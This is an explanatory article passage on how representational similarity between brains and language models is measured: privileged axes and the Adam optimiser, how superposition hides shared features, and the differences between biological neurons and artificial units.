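Khosla and colleagues found that privileged axes also require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. In the two-unit example, a later neuron needs one connection to detect the grandmother from the original units, but two to detect her from the rotated units.

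De Varda's group found a similar advantage in language models. They fitted weighted sums of the activations to decode linguistic properties, and in every model the weight was more concentrated in a few units with the native axes than with rotated ones. But the researchers fitted the sums themselves, so the result doesn't show that the models' later layers rely on the same few units. Also, a readout that uses few connections can explain the axes only if evolution or training favors it. A brain has to build and maintain every connection, whereas ordinary training doesn't favor language models that use fewer.

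The residual stream has no rectifiers of its own, so nonlinear units can't directly explain its privileged axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting weights during training, might be responsible. If the error falls four times as steeply along one weight as along another, plain gradient descent changes the first weight four times as much. Adam divides each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its first step changes both by the same amount. The direction of that step depends on which axes define the weights, so Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, treats the native axes differently from rotated ones.

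Adam also adjusts the weights that connect MLP neurons to the residual stream. If a dimension of the stream receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may take on their tuning. The theory of Yamins and Nayebi gives a reason for those neurons to match across models.

The growth of the native axes' advantage during training fits this explanation. In pairs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the average advantage rose from 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. The advantage is therefore mostly learned, but these results don't show whether Adam or something else about training produced it. Repeating the test on pairs of models trained with plain gradient descent would help to separate these explanations.

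### How superposition hides shared features

Two systems can represent the same features and still have units that correlate only weakly. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how feature superposition causes this. If a unit in one network responds only to the grandmother, and its best match in another network responds equally to her and two unrelated features, the correlation between them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the second unit mixes n features, the correlation is 1/√n. If one unit combines features 1 and 2 while the other combines 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5.

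By this formula, we would expect a correlation of 0.27 between language models if each unit in one model represented a single feature and each unit in the other mixed about 14. On its own, the score could equally mean that the models share few features.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights, yet they arranged their shared features so differently that almost no unit had a match score above 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the latents instead of the units. Match scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common.

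Superposition lowers distance-based scores too. Rotation preserves distances, but compressing features into fewer dimensions doesn't. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated the effect for two networks that represent the same n uncorrelated features with m units each, arranged at random. The expected score is about

m / (m + n + 1)

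For 1,000 features and 100 units, this is 100/1,101, or 0.09, even though the two networks represent exactly the same features. If each network had 500 units and they shared only half of their 1,000 features, it would be 0.5 × 500/1,501, or about 0.17. The second pair would appear more similar despite sharing fewer features, even if neither pair had lost any information.

Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of vision model, CLIP and DINO. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's autoencoder latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's original units did. This may overstate how much similarity superposition had hidden, because the researchers trained the autoencoders jointly to reconstruct both models' activations. There were also twice as many latents as units, so the prediction could use more variables.

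The random arrangement is close to a worst case. It is less plausible for brains because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, some preferences, such as those of face-selective cells, recur across individuals and species. If two systems tend to arrange their features in the same way, as the rotation tests suggest, superposition will hide less of what they share.

### Differences between neurons and units

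A neuron and an artificial unit with identical tuning would still differ greatly. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that neurons communicate through impulses, whereas artificial units pass on continuous values. An activation of 7.1 corresponds at best to an average firing rate, which a receiving neuron has to estimate from impulses that arrive over time. Responses with the same average rate can also carry different information, since the code in the face patches changes within a tenth of a second.

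Neurons are also noisy. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next, whereas a trained network normally gives the same activations every time. If half of the variation in a neuron's responses is noise, even a perfect model of its tuning can't achieve a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging over repeated presentations raises this limit, but recording time with patients and animals restricts the number of repetitions.

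Noise may affect the neural code itself as well as the measurements. In *A thesaurus for a neural population code*, Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2015) studied groups of neurons in the vertebrate retina and found clusters of activity patterns that differed considerably but meant nearly the same thing. A brain needs some such redundancy to be reliable. An artificial network can assign different meanings to two very similar patterns because it reproduces each one exactly.

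Neurons use energy each time they fire, so keeping most of them inactive saves the brain energy. In a standard artificial network, multiplying by zero usually takes as much computation as multiplying by ten, so sparse activity saves no computation unless the designers build the network to skip inactive units. Sparse codes in brains and artificial networks may therefore have different causes.

Brains and language models also learn at different speeds. Some concept cells acquire a new association within a few trials, but a language model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. A new fact in a prompt changes only the model's activations.

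The biggest practical difference may be that researchers can record every unit in a network but only a few dozen neurons in a session with a patient. If 0.5% of neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a certain actress, a sample of 40 neurons has an 18% chance of including at least one. The chance that samples from two patients both include one is about 3%. Researchers would therefore usually fail to find matching concept cells in two people even if both had millions of them.
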